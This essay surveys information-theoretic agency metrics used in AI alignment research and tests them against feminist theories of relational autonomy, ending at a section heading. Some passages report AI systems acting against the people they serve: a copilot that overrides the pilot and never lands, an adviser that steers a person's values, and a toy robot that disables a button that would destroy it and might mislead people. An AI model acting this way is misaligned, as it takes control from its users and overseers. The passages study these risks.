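# Relational autonomy and the measurement of human agency one person at a time in AI alignment

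## How AI researchers measure a person's agency

An agency metric assigns a number to how much a person can shape what happens. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with what people want and need, have built several such metrics, and nearly all of them score one person at a time. Many feminist and communitarian philosophers would find this picture of a person too solitary. On their accounts, called relational autonomy, a person's ability to govern her own life depends on her relations with other people, or partly consists in them. If they are right, a metric that scores each person separately may leave out some of what it should measure, and how much it leaves out depends on how the score is calculated.

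Researchers developed these metrics because an assistant, whether a robot or a program, usually does not know what the person it serves wants. Commonly, the assistant infers a goal from what the person does and works towards it. But people act against their stated goals, change them, or want something the designers did not include among the possible goals. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin et al., 2020) describes a hypothetical robot that operates a set of doors. A person wants to leave by door C, but the robot wrongly infers B. A robot that ignored goals and only tried to increase the person's options would open both B and C. It would leave door A shut because the person does not fit through it, and door D shut because it leads to the same place as C.

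A drop in this kind of score after an AI system is introduced may also be a sign that the system is taking options away from someone, even if nobody has noticed or complained yet.

### Empowerment

The score behind most of this work comes from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over noisy lines, and it needs a little vocabulary. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment: where the person stands, which doors are open. An action is a move the person can make. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, so it is simply a description of how someone behaves. Mutual information is the amount that a person's action tells an observer, on average, about the state that follows. Its unit is the bit, the information in the answer to one fair yes-or-no question. Picking out one of four equally likely things takes two such questions, or two bits.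 In symbols, for an action *a* and a later state *s*:

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [ p(s|a) / p(s) ]

Here p(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, p(s|a) is the probability of state s after that action, and p(s) is the probability of state s when the action is unknown.

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, turned this into a measure of control. They had animals and robots in mind and were looking for a single drive that would serve any creature whatever its task, which they summed up as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." Mutual information depends on how the agent happens to behave. They removed that dependence by taking the largest value over every possible way of choosing actions:

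E = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Klyubin and colleagues define A as a sequence of *n* actions and S as what the agent perceives *n* steps later. Engineers call this kind of maximum a channel capacity, the most information a line can carry when the sender uses it as well as possible. Klyubin and colleagues call it empowerment, and they use it to describe what the agent could do, which may be much more than it does.

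A person stands in a hall with four doors, each of which reliably leads to its own room. Her choice carries the most information about where she ends up when she picks each door with equal probability, so her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If every door instead opens onto a random room, knowing which door she picked doesn't help an observer predict where she will be. In the formula, p(s|a) equals p(s) throughout, so the logarithm is zero and so is her empowerment, although she still has four doors to choose from and may still land in any of the four rooms. Most real situations fall between these two cases. If each door leads to its own room seven times in ten and to each of the other rooms one time in ten, her empowerment is about 0.64 bits, roughly two thirds less than with reliable doors.

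The score also depends on which outcomes researchers choose to count as different. On an empty grid, where an agent can step to a neighbouring cell or stay put, Klyubin and colleagues found that empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells within reach. An agent that can reach 61 cells in five steps has 5.93 bits. A fixed box blocks some routes and lowers a nearby agent's empowerment by a few hundredths of a bit. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent now also controls where the box ends up. This gain disappears if the agent cannot perceive the box, because the original definition counts only effects that the agent can sense. The companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, *Empowerment*, gives the reason for this restriction. A neurosurgeon may notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive the effect, you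 will never know that you have that control. Later work on assistants mostly dropped the restriction and measured the information that reaches the state of the world.

Finding the maximum takes a lot of computation, and some later researchers instead measure effective empowerment, which is the information that a person's actions carry about later states under the policy she actually follows. In the hall with four reliable doors, someone who takes the first door half the time and splits the rest evenly scores 1.79 bits. Someone who always takes the first door scores zero, because an observer who knows her habits learns nothing from watching her choose. Her empowerment is still 2 bits, since she could take any of the other doors. Effective empowerment therefore gives a person who has made up her mind the same score as a person whose doors open at random. This is an odd result for a measure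 of agency, and it most affects people with firm commitments.

### Assistants that learn to raise the score

The original idea was for an agent to seek empowerment for itself, but a machine can act as an assistant if it maximises someone else's empowerment instead. Du and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. They added the human's estimated empowerment, multiplied by a weight that set its importance, to the ordinary reward for a task.

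Their first test used a grid on which heavy blocks, which only the assistant can move, hem in a simulated person. With the person boxed in at the centre, an assistant that inferred her goal from a list of two succeeded every time if the true goal was on the list, taking 2.57 steps on average. Success fell to 55% when the true goal was missing from the list, and to 50% when every cell was a candidate. In the failed trials, the assistant put a block on the true goal and the person stopped beside it to wait. Her waiting gave the assistant no new information about her goal, so neither of them moved again. The empowerment assistant succeeded in all 100 trials but needed 4.8 steps. These results suggest that inferring goals works better when the list is short and accurate, and that empowerment is safer otherwise.

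The exact computation was too slow for work with real people, so Du and colleagues simulated a handful of random action sequences from the current state and used the variance of the end points as the score. In the four-doors example, doors that open at random scatter people as widely as reliable ones do, so variance alone cannot distinguish control from noise. Du and colleagues acknowledge that this proxy assumes that noise is small and the same everywhere.

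It still worked well enough in their user study. Twenty people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to set a craft down between two flags. Each played 50 rounds with each of two software copilots that could alter the player's commands but could not observe where the flags were. They landed 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with the one that had the empowerment bonus. It is less clear whether they had more control. Their average rating of their own control rose from 3.6 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions. Some players' comments suggested that the craft had become steadier while their own left and right thrusters had become weaker. When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. A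 craft has more options while hovering than after landing, so rewarding a copilot only for preserving options gives it an incentive never to land.

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn from observation alone, without a simulator. They scored the choice available to another agent, the leader, in three ways, each requiring less computation than the one before. The first counts the states the leader can reach within a set number of steps. The second takes the entropy of the leader's later state, which measures in bits how unpredictable that state is. The third takes the entropy of the leader's next action. When each action has only one possible result, the entropy of the later state equals effective empowerment. When results are partly random, the entropy also counts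 that noise, which is the same problem variance has.

The leaders in these experiments were all programs. In one small maze, the helper could hold open a door that the leader needed, and it learned to do so if it looked far enough ahead. In a foraging game that takes two players to pick an apple, helpers trained to increase the leader's choice did about as well as helpers that shared the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers trained on the choice score protected a fleeing leader better than helpers trained on the leader's reward, probably because the choice score gave feedback at every moment, whereas the reward came only when someone caught the leader.

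The most instructive result is a failure in another maze, where the leader's apple lay at the end of a dead-end passage. Because a dead end offers few moves, a helper with a short horizon blocked the entrance to preserve the leader's options. With a longer horizon, the helper left the way clear. In the same maze, the method of Du and colleagues left the way clear at the shortest horizon but blocked it at both longer ones. Franzmeyer and colleagues attribute the difference to the proxy Du and colleagues use, which mixes the assistant's own empowerment with the person's.

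The term "effective empowerment" comes from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024), which needed a version of the measure that would work when states are complicated, as when the assistant receives images. The system learns to predict later states both with and without knowledge of the human's current action, and the gap between the two predictions becomes the assistant's reward. When the human's action makes no difference, the predictions agree and the assistant receives no reward.

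On the block grid with two obstacles, the new method matched the older one but learned more slowly. With more obstacles, it did much better than the older method, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The other test, again with a simulated human, was Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen. In its cramped layout, the team scored about 91 with the new assistant, 69 with a random one and 5 with the older method.

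Myers and colleagues also proved a link between the score and what people want. Over a long enough horizon, a high effective empowerment guarantees the person at least a certain average reward:

√E ≤ (β/e) × average reward

Here β expresses how consistently the person picks better actions over worse ones, and e is the usual constant, about 2.72. The proof assumes that every state is reachable and that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states. It depends heavily on the second assumption, but actual human goals cluster, and many concern particular other people.

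In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) later applied the idea to language models that help with programming. When a programmer writes boilerplate, the next line is easy to predict, so her typing carries little information about how the program will turn out. They trained the assistant to write these predictable stretches and to stop where the text becomes hard to predict, which is where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often. It also made 38% fewer suggestions. This is probably the best evidence so far that the approach helps people with real work, although the study measured preference and acceptance rather than the programmers' control.

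Each of these studies measures the options of exactly one agent. The game of tag had three helpers and a pack of pursuers, but only the leader had a score. Myers and colleagues state that their work "assumes there is a single human agent". They add that this agent could be read as everybody except the assistant combined, and that a designer who singles out one individual instead should think hard about whom to choose, given how unequally people have held power in the past. Combining everybody gives a total that doesn't show how much power each person has.

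### How obedient systems can narrow a person's options

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that faithfully doing what people intend, without measuring their agency, is not enough to protect it. Upbringing, custom and advertising all shape what a person wants, and a capable AI system would too. A system rewarded for satisfying intentions can therefore succeed either by solving the problem the person set or by shifting the person towards wanting things that are easier to supply. The second will often take less effort. The person would not necessarily notice, because, as psychology experiments have shown, how much control people feel they have can differ from how much they actually have.

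Mitelut and colleagues built a small simulation to show the mechanism. A simulated person chooses 10,000 times among four options that pay equally well in the long run. Outside influences randomly raise or lower the value she places on each option, and she keeps using all four. Then she gets an AI adviser that is truthful, knows what she values and has no aims of its own. It recommends the option it expects her to value most, and each recommendation raises that value slightly, by one two-hundredth of the size of the random influences. She ends up choosing one option nearly every time, because the random influences tend to cancel out while the recommendations keep favouring whichever option is already ahead. Fixing the adviser's estimate of her values at the starting point weakened the effect but did not stop it. A hard limit on how far the adviser could move any value did preserve all four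 options, though Mitelut and colleagues call this result trivial.

They present the simulation as a toy example, and they built in the feedback that produces the collapse. The simulation shows that the worry is coherent, but it doesn't show how strongly real advice feeds back into real values.

Neither measure of empowerment distinguishes a person whom a machine has steered from a person who has found what she wants. All four options remain available, but the person stops choosing three of them. If each option counts as its own outcome, her empowerment stays at 2 bits, and an alarm based on it would not go off. Her effective empowerment falls from nearly 2 bits towards zero, so an alarm based on that would go off. But it would also go off if she had tried all four options and, with no adviser, come to love one of them.

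To remedy this, Mitelut and colleagues propose scoring agency explicitly, separately from intentions, and making the system pursue both. Their formula lists the goals open to a person that would serve her well-being, values each by its long-run worth to her and her capacity to achieve it, and adds up the values, with a special weight on any goal that an action makes worse. They then extend the sum to everyone the action affects. This covers far more people than the assistants' scores do, but still assesses each person separately.

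### The relational objection

Myers and colleagues mention a case that their own method would handle badly. A family that has a child gives up many possible holidays, but nobody wants an assistant to steer families away from having children for that reason. The researchers list this case as a safety risk, a conflict between a person's goal and her range of options. A philosopher of relational autonomy would also notice that the parents decide together, and that they gain a relationship while each becomes less free to act alone.

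Person-by-person metrics score each person separately and derive any group score from those scores alone. They treat other people as part of a person's surroundings, on the same footing as doors and boxes. The objection to them is that if relations help make up a person's agency, separate scores cannot fully account for it, however carefully one adds them up. This objection also applies beyond assistants with a single user. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) scores whole populations and still adopts "individualism" as a design principle.

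Whether the objection succeeds depends on cases, and three kinds are the hardest for the formulas to handle. The simplest is interdependence, where what one person can do depends on what others are doing. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) found in simulated grids that an assistant that clears the way for its user may block a bystander. Care is harder to judge, because a parent who holds a toddler back from the road limits what the child can do at that moment, but does so for the child's sake and gives up some of her own freedom. In a shared project, such as a duet, two people do something neither could do alone, so it is unclear whose agency score should include it.

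## A power score for populations built from separate persons

The assistants described so far each increase the options of a single agent. An AI system that acts among many people also needs a way to weigh one person's gains against another's losses. Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and independent researcher Ram Potham published the most explicit attempt to supply one, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, in August 2026. They draw on the capability approach, associated with the economist Amartya Sen, which judges how well off people are by what they are really able to do and be. They object that empowerment measures information and has no clear meaning in terms of the goals a person could attain.

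The power score is derived by writing down requirements, called axioms, and proving which formulas meet them. Anyone who dislikes what the formula does can therefore often trace that behaviour to a particular axiom and ask whether to keep it.

### From a single goal to a person's power

The AI system, which Heitzig and Potham call a robot whatever form it takes, has a model of how the world changes when people act. For each person, it also has a list of goals she might have and a prediction of how she would behave under each one. It does not guess which of these goals she actually has. A goal is the set of states in which the world is as she would want it.

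The lowest level of the formula scores one person's capability to attain one goal, C, which is a probability with a penalty for delay:

C = 1 if the goal already holds

C = γ × (the average of C over the possible next states) if it does not

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and C is zero if the story ends with the goal unmet. With γ = 0.9, a goal that a person is certain to reach in two steps scores 0.81. If she has an even chance of reaching it at the next step and no chance later, it scores 0.45. The axioms for this level allow more than one formula, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest one that fits.

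The next level combines all her possible goals into her individual power, I:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The sum runs over every goal on her list. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so a goal she can reach reliably counts for more than two goals that she can reach half the time each. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting ζ to 2. In the hall with four doors, if each of her four possible goals is to be in a different room and we ignore the small discount for delay, the two measures compare as follows.

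| What the doors do | Empowerment | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| Each leads to its own room | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Each leads to its own room seven times in ten | 0.64 bits | 0.97 bits |
| All lead to the same room | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Each leads to a random room | 0 bits | −2 bits |

Empowerment is zero whether the outcome is fixed or random, but individual power differs between the two cases. The suggested value of 2 for ζ comes from this comparison because it makes the scale symmetrical, with 2 bits when the person decides everything and −2 when chance does.

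Individual power also avoids the odd result that effective empowerment gives for people with firm commitments. Someone who always takes the first door keeps her 2 bits, because the robot's model covers what she would do if she wanted a different room. The drawback is that the score cannot reflect a change in what she wants, because it depends on what she could attain for each goal, not on which goal she has. In the simulation by Mitelut and colleagues, where an adviser gradually led a person to choose one option out of four, her individual power would stay at 2 bits throughout.

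Because the score rests on predicted behaviour, it allows for mistakes. Suppose a person faces a menu of *k* options and picks the one she wants with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where β measures how reliably she chooses. Heitzig and Potham show that her power is greatest when *k* is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has 19 options and gives her 2.4 bits of power. A hundred options would give her only 1.5 bits because she would so often pick the wrong one, but an assistant that maximised empowerment would still keep adding options.

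A similar calculation applies to orders. If a person who wants one of two tasks done gives the wrong order one time in ten, and γ is 0.99, the robot does best to ask her to confirm once before it acts. This raises her capability for each task from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking twice would give a slightly lower value than asking once, because it adds delay and she might also slip when confirming.

### From persons to a population

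Aggregate power, P, combines the individual scores into one number for everybody at a given moment:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

Here the sum runs over people, and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how much inequality matters. When ξ = 1, a person with I bits, who can in effect attain 2^I different goals, adds 1/2^I to the sum. If two people have 2 bits each, each can attain four goals, so the sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, and P is 1. If one has 1 bit and the other has 3, the sum is 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, and P is about 0.68. The equal pair scores higher, even though its goals total eight and the unequal pair's total ten.

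The person with the least power therefore matters most. In the unequal pair, P would stay below 1 however many options the robot gave the stronger person, but giving the weaker person one extra bit would raise P to 1.42.

Heitzig and Potham are particularly concerned with the loss of a person's last binary choice, which takes her from two options to one, or from 1 bit to 0. They prove that if *k* is no greater than 2^ξ − 1, no gain to *k* other people who also start with 1 bit can offset this loss. With ξ = 1, this result covers a gain to one other person. Two people with 1 bit each give a sum of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the first loses her choice, her term rises to 1, and the sum exceeds 1 however much the second gains.

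With a third person, the protection fails. The sum then starts at 3/2. After the loss, it is 1 plus two terms that shrink as the other two people gain, and it falls below 3/2 once each of them has more than 2 bits. So at ξ = 1, taking away one person's last choice counts as an improvement if two others go from two options each to five. Preventing gains to a million people from outweighing her loss requires a ξ of about 20, and for eight billion people about 33. At such values, P depends almost entirely on whoever has least. Heitzig and Potham grant that this much aversion to inequality may look extreme, but defend it by appealing to the idea that each individual has certain minimal rights.

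An earlier version of the theory, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), recommended setting ξ to at least 1 to protect the last bit, and used 1 in its experiment. According to the later proof, a value of 1 is enough for a world of two people.

The aversion to inequality also applies to bits of power, which may not be distributed like money or other resources. If each extra unit of a resource adds the same number of bits as the last, or fewer, the robot splits the resource equally. If power grows fast enough with resources, the robot may concentrate the resource instead. Heitzig and Potham give an example with two people where power equals the square of a person's share. The robot then does best to give everything to one person, because an equal split would leave each with only a quarter of a bit.

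The total also falls as the number of people rises. One person with 2 bits gives P = 2, two such people give 1, and four give 0. For this reason Heitzig and Potham suggest reading P, when it is negative, as a measure of disempowerment. They take the set of people as given. If it could change, every birth would lower P unless it raised other people's power enough to compensate. They expect large-scale use of the formula to raise the familiar problems of population ethics, the branch of philosophy that studies how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people.

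### What the axioms force

Five of the axioms matter most for the relational objection. One governs the step from a person's goals to that person's score, and the other four govern the step from individual scores to the population's score.

Neutrality requires a person's power to depend only on how likely she is to achieve each of her goals, not on what those goals are, so the formula must give every goal on the list the same weight. A person gets as much credit for being able to lock her neighbour's gate as for being able to open her own. The neighbour's score may fall as a result, but the first person's does not.

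Under the axiom Heitzig and Potham call Individualism, P depends only on the individual scores, so any two situations with the same list of scores have the same P. For example, if each person has 2 bits, P is 1 both for a couple who share a home and for two strangers who never meet. Social life can affect the scores themselves, and usually will, but it can't affect P in any other way.

Anonymity also requires that P not depend on who has which score. If a parent has 5 bits and a toddler has 1, swapping their scores doesn't change P. In welfare economics, this kind of rule stops a designer from favouring one person's interests because of rank or sex. It does this by removing every role from the calculation, including roles that many people think carry special responsibilities.

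Independence requires that a person whose score is the same under two choices have no influence on which choice ranks higher. Suppose a robot can give an extra bit of power to either Ana or Cem, and Ben's score is the same either way. Ignoring Ben's score seems right if he is a stranger, but less clearly so if he is Ana's husband and has far more power than she does. The extra bit might then matter more for Ana's standing in the marriage than comparing her score with Cem's would show.

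Anonymity, Independence and the technical requirement that P rise smoothly with each person's score together require P to be a function of a sum with one term for each person, where each term depends only on that person's score. A further axiom requires that adding an all-powerful person leave P unchanged, which fixes the same curve for populations of every size.

Inequality aversion, which economists call the Pigou–Dalton principle, requires P to rise when some power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one without reversing their positions. This rules out adding up everyone's bits, which would give the pair with 2 bits each and the pair with 1 and 3 the same total of 4. Combined with the requirement that slowing everything down equally should not change any ranking, inequality aversion leaves only the curve −2^(−ξI), up to a constant factor. Choosing the value of ξ requires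 a moral judgement, because the proofs do not determine it.

The derivation is valuable because it shows that these choices are linked. A critic who wants to add a term to P for the relationship between two people has to give up the axiom of Individualism, and usually Independence as well, and then say what should replace them.

### Time, uncertainty and a first test

The last steps extend the score over time and over possible futures:

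L = −log₂ E[ ( Σ γᵣᵗ 2^(−ηP) )^ρ ]

The sum covers every time step *t* from now on, γᵣ discounts later steps, and E averages over possible futures. A positive η (eta) favours steady levels of power over uneven ones, and a larger ρ (rho) favours safe prospects over gambles. The robot is more likely to take actions with higher long-term scores, but it does not always choose the highest-scoring one. Heitzig and Potham avoid full maximisation because their metrics "will almost certainly miss some subtle but potentially important aspects" of power.

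Because the formula combines people first and moments second, it keeps less track of separate persons than it could. It gives the same score to a world where two people take turns at having 1 bit and 3 bits and a world where one person always has 1 bit and the other always has 3. At every moment both worlds have one person at each level, so P is about 0.68 throughout. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that scores each person's whole life before combining people, and with suitable settings this can tell the two worlds apart. They chose to combine people first for practical reasons, including that it gives a running figure for the population and is common in long-term economics.

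Because the robot looks ahead, it can also act against what a person wants now. In a simple model with one person, the robot usually leaves its pause button working but disables a button that would destroy it, because once destroyed it could never help her again. Heitzig and Potham also considered a pill that would put a person into a permanent coma. With their example values, the robot provides the pill only if the chance that she will take it is below one in a million. These are toy problems, but they show that a robot can refuse someone an option to protect her own future power, without considering anyone else.

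The experiment in the 2025 version placed a robot and one simulated person on a small grid. A locked door separated the person from the square she wanted to reach. The robot did not know which square that was and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of her way. The last step is the most telling because a robot in the doorway would have left her as confined as before.

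This is reasonable evidence that the individual score can produce helpful behaviour, at least on a small grid, but it is not evidence about populations. The experiment had only one person, so P was just her own power multiplied by ξ, and no comparison between people was needed. Heitzig and Potham leave further testing to a companion paper and describe an assessment in large environments with real people as "crucially needed".

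### Four places where individualism enters

The formula is individualist in four places, and a designer could change any one of them while keeping most of the others.

Every value of I belongs to a single person, and what two people could bring about by acting together has no score of its own. This is a choice that the mathematics does not require, and Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could score groups as well.

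Another is how the robot treats other people when it works out one person's chances. Suppose opening a heavy gate takes two people, and Ana wants it open. Ben has four possible goals, and only one would lead him to help. The robot doesn't assume which goal Ben has, so it averages over all four. Ana's capability for the open gate is therefore 1/4, and with ζ = 2 it adds only 1/16 to the sum used to calculate her score. Yet if Ben shares her goal, they can open the gate whenever they like. Ana would get the same figure from a gate with a faulty motor that worked one time in four.

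The averaging allows for some cooperation. If Ana and Ben have promised each other to open the gate, the promise is part of the state of the world, and a model of human behaviour may predict that Ben will keep it whatever else he wants, which raises Ana's chance. But the robot still treats Ben's promise as a fact about Ana's surroundings, like a repair to the motor. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that they did not study how people influence each other's power. They also foresee that the robot might mislead people about one another's intentions if false beliefs would help them attain more goals.

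Goals are a third place where the formula treats people separately. A person's goals can concern others, such as her sister's recovery, but the formula assigns each goal to one person. If every member of a choir wants the concert to go well, the formula counts that goal once for each singer and cannot represent it as something they want together.

Weighting all goals equally causes a separate problem. A woman who can either have any one of 64 flavours of ice cream or make peace with her brother has 65 goals within reach and about 6.02 bits of power. Losing the chance to make peace would lower her power by 0.02 bits, the same as losing pistachio. Heitzig and Potham recognise that listing many variations of one kind of goal will distort the score. They suggest that a later version could replace the plain sum with an average weighted by what the robot has learned about people's actual goals.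 This would help in the ice cream case, but the choir would still have a separate goal for each singer, and the approach would lose the agnosticism about goals that sets it apart.

The final step combines the individual scores into P. Even if a better model captured every way in which people help and hinder each other, the axiom of Individualism would make P depend only on those scores. If a designer changed only this step, for instance by making P reward equality between partners, the earlier steps would stay the same, and the robot would still compute Ana's chances by averaging over Ben's goals.

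The four differ in how easily they can be changed. A designer can change the weights on goals with a small edit to a sum. Treating Ben as a partner requires the robot to know something about what people want together, which Heitzig and Potham deliberately left out. Scoring groups requires deciding which groups count, and *n* people can form 2ⁿ − 1 groups, which is more than a thousand for a party of ten.

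### Ethical, ontological and methodological individualism

Critics called the capability approach individualistic long before anyone turned the approach into a formula for robots. In *Critiques and Debates*, a chapter of her book on the approach, Ingrid Robeyns (2017) replies that this criticism conflates several different claims.

Ethical individualism is the claim that only individual persons ultimately matter morally, so evaluating a situation means asking how it affects individuals, directly or indirectly. Ontological individualism is the claim that a society is nothing more than individuals and their properties. Methodological individualism, in the sense most relevant here, is the claim that individuals and their properties can explain everything that happens in society. Robeyns uses the term for a broader doctrine that also includes the ontological claim, but she considers the explanatory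 part probably the most important and notes that many people reduce the doctrine to it.

A person can hold the ethical claim and reject the other two. Robeyns does, and she argues that the capability approach does as well. Someone may think that families and languages are more than the people in them and can't be explained by looking at individuals alone, and still care about them only because of what they do for people. In Robeyns's example, two men, Jaap and Joseph, own the same kind of bicycle. Jaap's town has cycle lanes and little crime, while Joseph's has poor roads and many thieves, so the same bicycle gives Joseph less ability to get around safely. This difference comes from their societies, but it matters because of how it affects the two men.

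In this example, thieves and bad roads lower Joseph's chance of reaching his goals, so the formula gives him a lower score. The formula does not commit Heitzig and Potham to ontological individualism, because a state of the world can include laws, marriages and customs, whatever these ultimately consist of. The model describes what people do together as a combination of separate actions, one for each person. This is a convenient way to set up the calculation, and someone who believes in irreducible social groups could accept it as such.

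The formula also does not commit Heitzig and Potham to methodological individualism. It takes predictions of human behaviour as an input and does not explain where the behaviour comes from. Those predictions may rest on norms that no individual made. Heitzig and Potham describe a robot that drives on the right because people expect one another to do so and have made it a habit. A sociologist who thinks that structures explain more than individuals do could supply the behaviour model without changing the rest of the calculation.

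A second example from Robeyns poses a harder problem for the formula. Sarah and Sigal are equally able six-year-olds in a country with free schooling. Sigal's parents are graduates, while people around Sarah pay little attention to study, and the two girls will probably come to want different things. Robeyns says they start with the same set of capabilities, but argues that a good theory will also account for how their surroundings shape their choices. Individual power leaves this influence out because it ignores people's actual goals. As long as Sarah would get to university if she wanted to, her score matches Sigal's, however unlikely she is ever to want to. This would remain true even if the robot had a perfect account of social structure.

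The formula does commit a designer to ethical individualism, at least when it is the robot's whole objective. The robot then has reason to act only where the action affects some individual's score. The survival of a language, for example, counts only through its effect on what its speakers can attain. Heitzig and Potham do not claim that their score captures everything of value, and they also discuss using it as a limit on a robot that has some other task. That use commits them to less, because the other task could serve values of any kind.

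The axiom of Individualism is much stronger than ethical individualism. Ethical individualism allows any effect on a person to count, including how others treat her and whether she stands as an equal among them. The axiom allows only one number per person to count, and the lower levels of the formula determine how the robot calculates it. Someone can therefore agree that only persons matter and still reject the axiom, because they think part of what matters to persons is how their powers relate to each other.

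This combination of views is already familiar within the capability approach. *Individualism and the Capability Approach*, a chapter on this debate, explains that the approach adopts ethical individualism and argues that it must also account for capabilities that people can achieve only through collective action. The economist Frances Stewart has called for attention to the capabilities of groups, because inequalities between groups help to explain violent conflict. But Robeyns reports that Stewart defines a group's capability as the average of its members' capabilities. A capability that no member has alone would therefore add nothing to the group's score.

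## What relational autonomy means

A critic who says that measuring agency with one number per person leaves out the relations between people has to explain what is missing. Philosophers of relational autonomy have tried to do this, although they disagree about how large a part other people play in a person's ability to run her own life. They were responding to an account that gave other people almost no part in it.

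### Autonomy as endorsement

Autonomy in this literature means self-government, or acting on motives and values that are one's own. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed a way to tell which desires are a person's own, and Lee's *Relational approaches to personal autonomy* (2023) illustrates it with cake. A person who wants cake and eats it acts autonomously if she also wants that desire to move her, but not if she wishes she didn't have the desire. The desire for cake is a first-order desire, and the wish about that desire is a second-order volition. Frankfurt later spoke of a person identifying wholeheartedly with what moves her.

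Gerald Dworkin thought that Frankfurt's test covered too short a period. On his account, an autonomous person has a lasting capacity to reflect on her desires and to accept or change them in light of her higher values. He also required that her reflection be free of interference such as brainwashing, blackmail or misinformation. Frankfurt's test lacks this requirement, so a person would pass it even if a hypnotist had planted both a desire and her wholehearted endorsement of it.

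Many feminist philosophers objected that philosophers in the wider tradition pictured the autonomous person as a self-sufficient man. Lee retells Marilyn Friedman's example of the painter Paul Gauguin, who left his family to look for subjects in Tahiti. His admirers saw this as proof of his independence, though his work depended on his family's support. A woman who left in the same way could expect to be told, as Nora's husband tells her in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, that she is a wife and mother before anything else.

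This charge applies more to a popular ideal than to Frankfurt or Dworkin. Neither requires anyone to be self-sufficient, and a man who spends years nursing his mother passes both tests if he endorses doing so. Lee also grants that no theory of autonomy seriously denies that people are social beings. The more damaging objection is that the tests count some people as autonomous who seem to be living by someone else's will.

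The philosopher Thomas Hill described one such person, the Deferential Wife, an example used throughout the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his job, leaving her friends behind. She rarely forms interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She doesn't defer in exchange for his deference on other matters. Andrea Westlund points out that she seems to have no mixed feelings about any of this, so she easily meets Frankfurt's condition. Dworkin could deny that she is autonomous if her upbringing amounted to indoctrination, but many girls learn to defer without being indoctrinated.

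An agency metric will give this woman a score even though nobody designed it to judge whether a desire is a person's own. Suppose four lives might be open to her: carrying on as she is, taking a job of her own, moving back to her old city, or living alone. With ζ = 2 and no discount for delay, her scores depend on her circumstances as follows.

| The wife's circumstances | Empowerment | Individual power |
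|---|---|---|
| She could change her life, and would if she came to want to | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| She could change her life, but nine times in ten would defer whatever she wanted | 2 bits | 0.04 bits |
| She needs her husband's permission, and he always gives it | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| She has no way out | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Under Heitzig and Potham's formula, a wife has 2 bits of individual power if she would act on a new goal and 0.04 bits if she would defer anyway. Both figures could describe the same woman, because the formula requires a prediction of what she would do under each possible goal. A designer who thinks deference is her goal will predict that she would behave differently with a different goal. A designer who thinks it is an ingrained habit will predict that she would go on deferring even if she longed for a job. The designer has to choose between these predictions, and that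 choice is close to the question on which philosophers of autonomy disagree.

Effective empowerment, which depends on what she actually does, distinguishes her from a woman who chooses freely only if the designer includes her husband's wishes in the description of the state. Suppose that every Friday he picks one of four restaurants at random and she books it. To an observer who doesn't know his choice, her phone call carries 2 bits of information about where they will eat, as much as if she had made the choice. If the description of the state includes his request, her call adds no information and she scores zero.

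### Two distinctions

Relational accounts of autonomy are either causal or constitutive. On a causal account, relations with other people can help to produce, sustain or damage autonomy, but autonomy itself lies in the person's own capacities. On a constitutive account, relations or social conditions are part of what autonomy is. *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (Khader, 2020) gives a test for the difference. If two women with identical psychologies but different social conditions can differ in how autonomous they are, then autonomy consists partly in those conditions.

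The other distinction is between procedural and substantive accounts. On a procedural account, a choice is autonomous if the person arrived at it in the right way, whatever she chose. On a strongly substantive account, some things cannot be chosen autonomously. Hill took this view of his own example, the Deferential Wife. He held that she fails to respect herself as a moral equal, so her choice to serve cannot be autonomous however carefully she makes it.

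Weakly substantive accounts put no direct limit on what a person may choose, but they require her to have certain attitudes towards herself, such as self-respect. Paul Benson gives the example of an excitable, imaginative woman whose husband, a doctor, treats her temperament as an illness. She trusts him and medical science, so she comes to doubt her own competence for reasons that seem good to her. She can still reason properly, but Benson thinks she has lost autonomy because she no longer sees herself as fit to answer for what she does.

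Under Heitzig and Potham's Neutrality axiom, a person's score cannot depend on what her goals are, which puts their formula on the procedural side of this divide. Procedural theorists have a similar motive, since they don't want philosophers to decide which ways of life count as self-governed. But they examine how a person came to want what she wants, and the formula includes nothing like that.

### Relations as causes of autonomy

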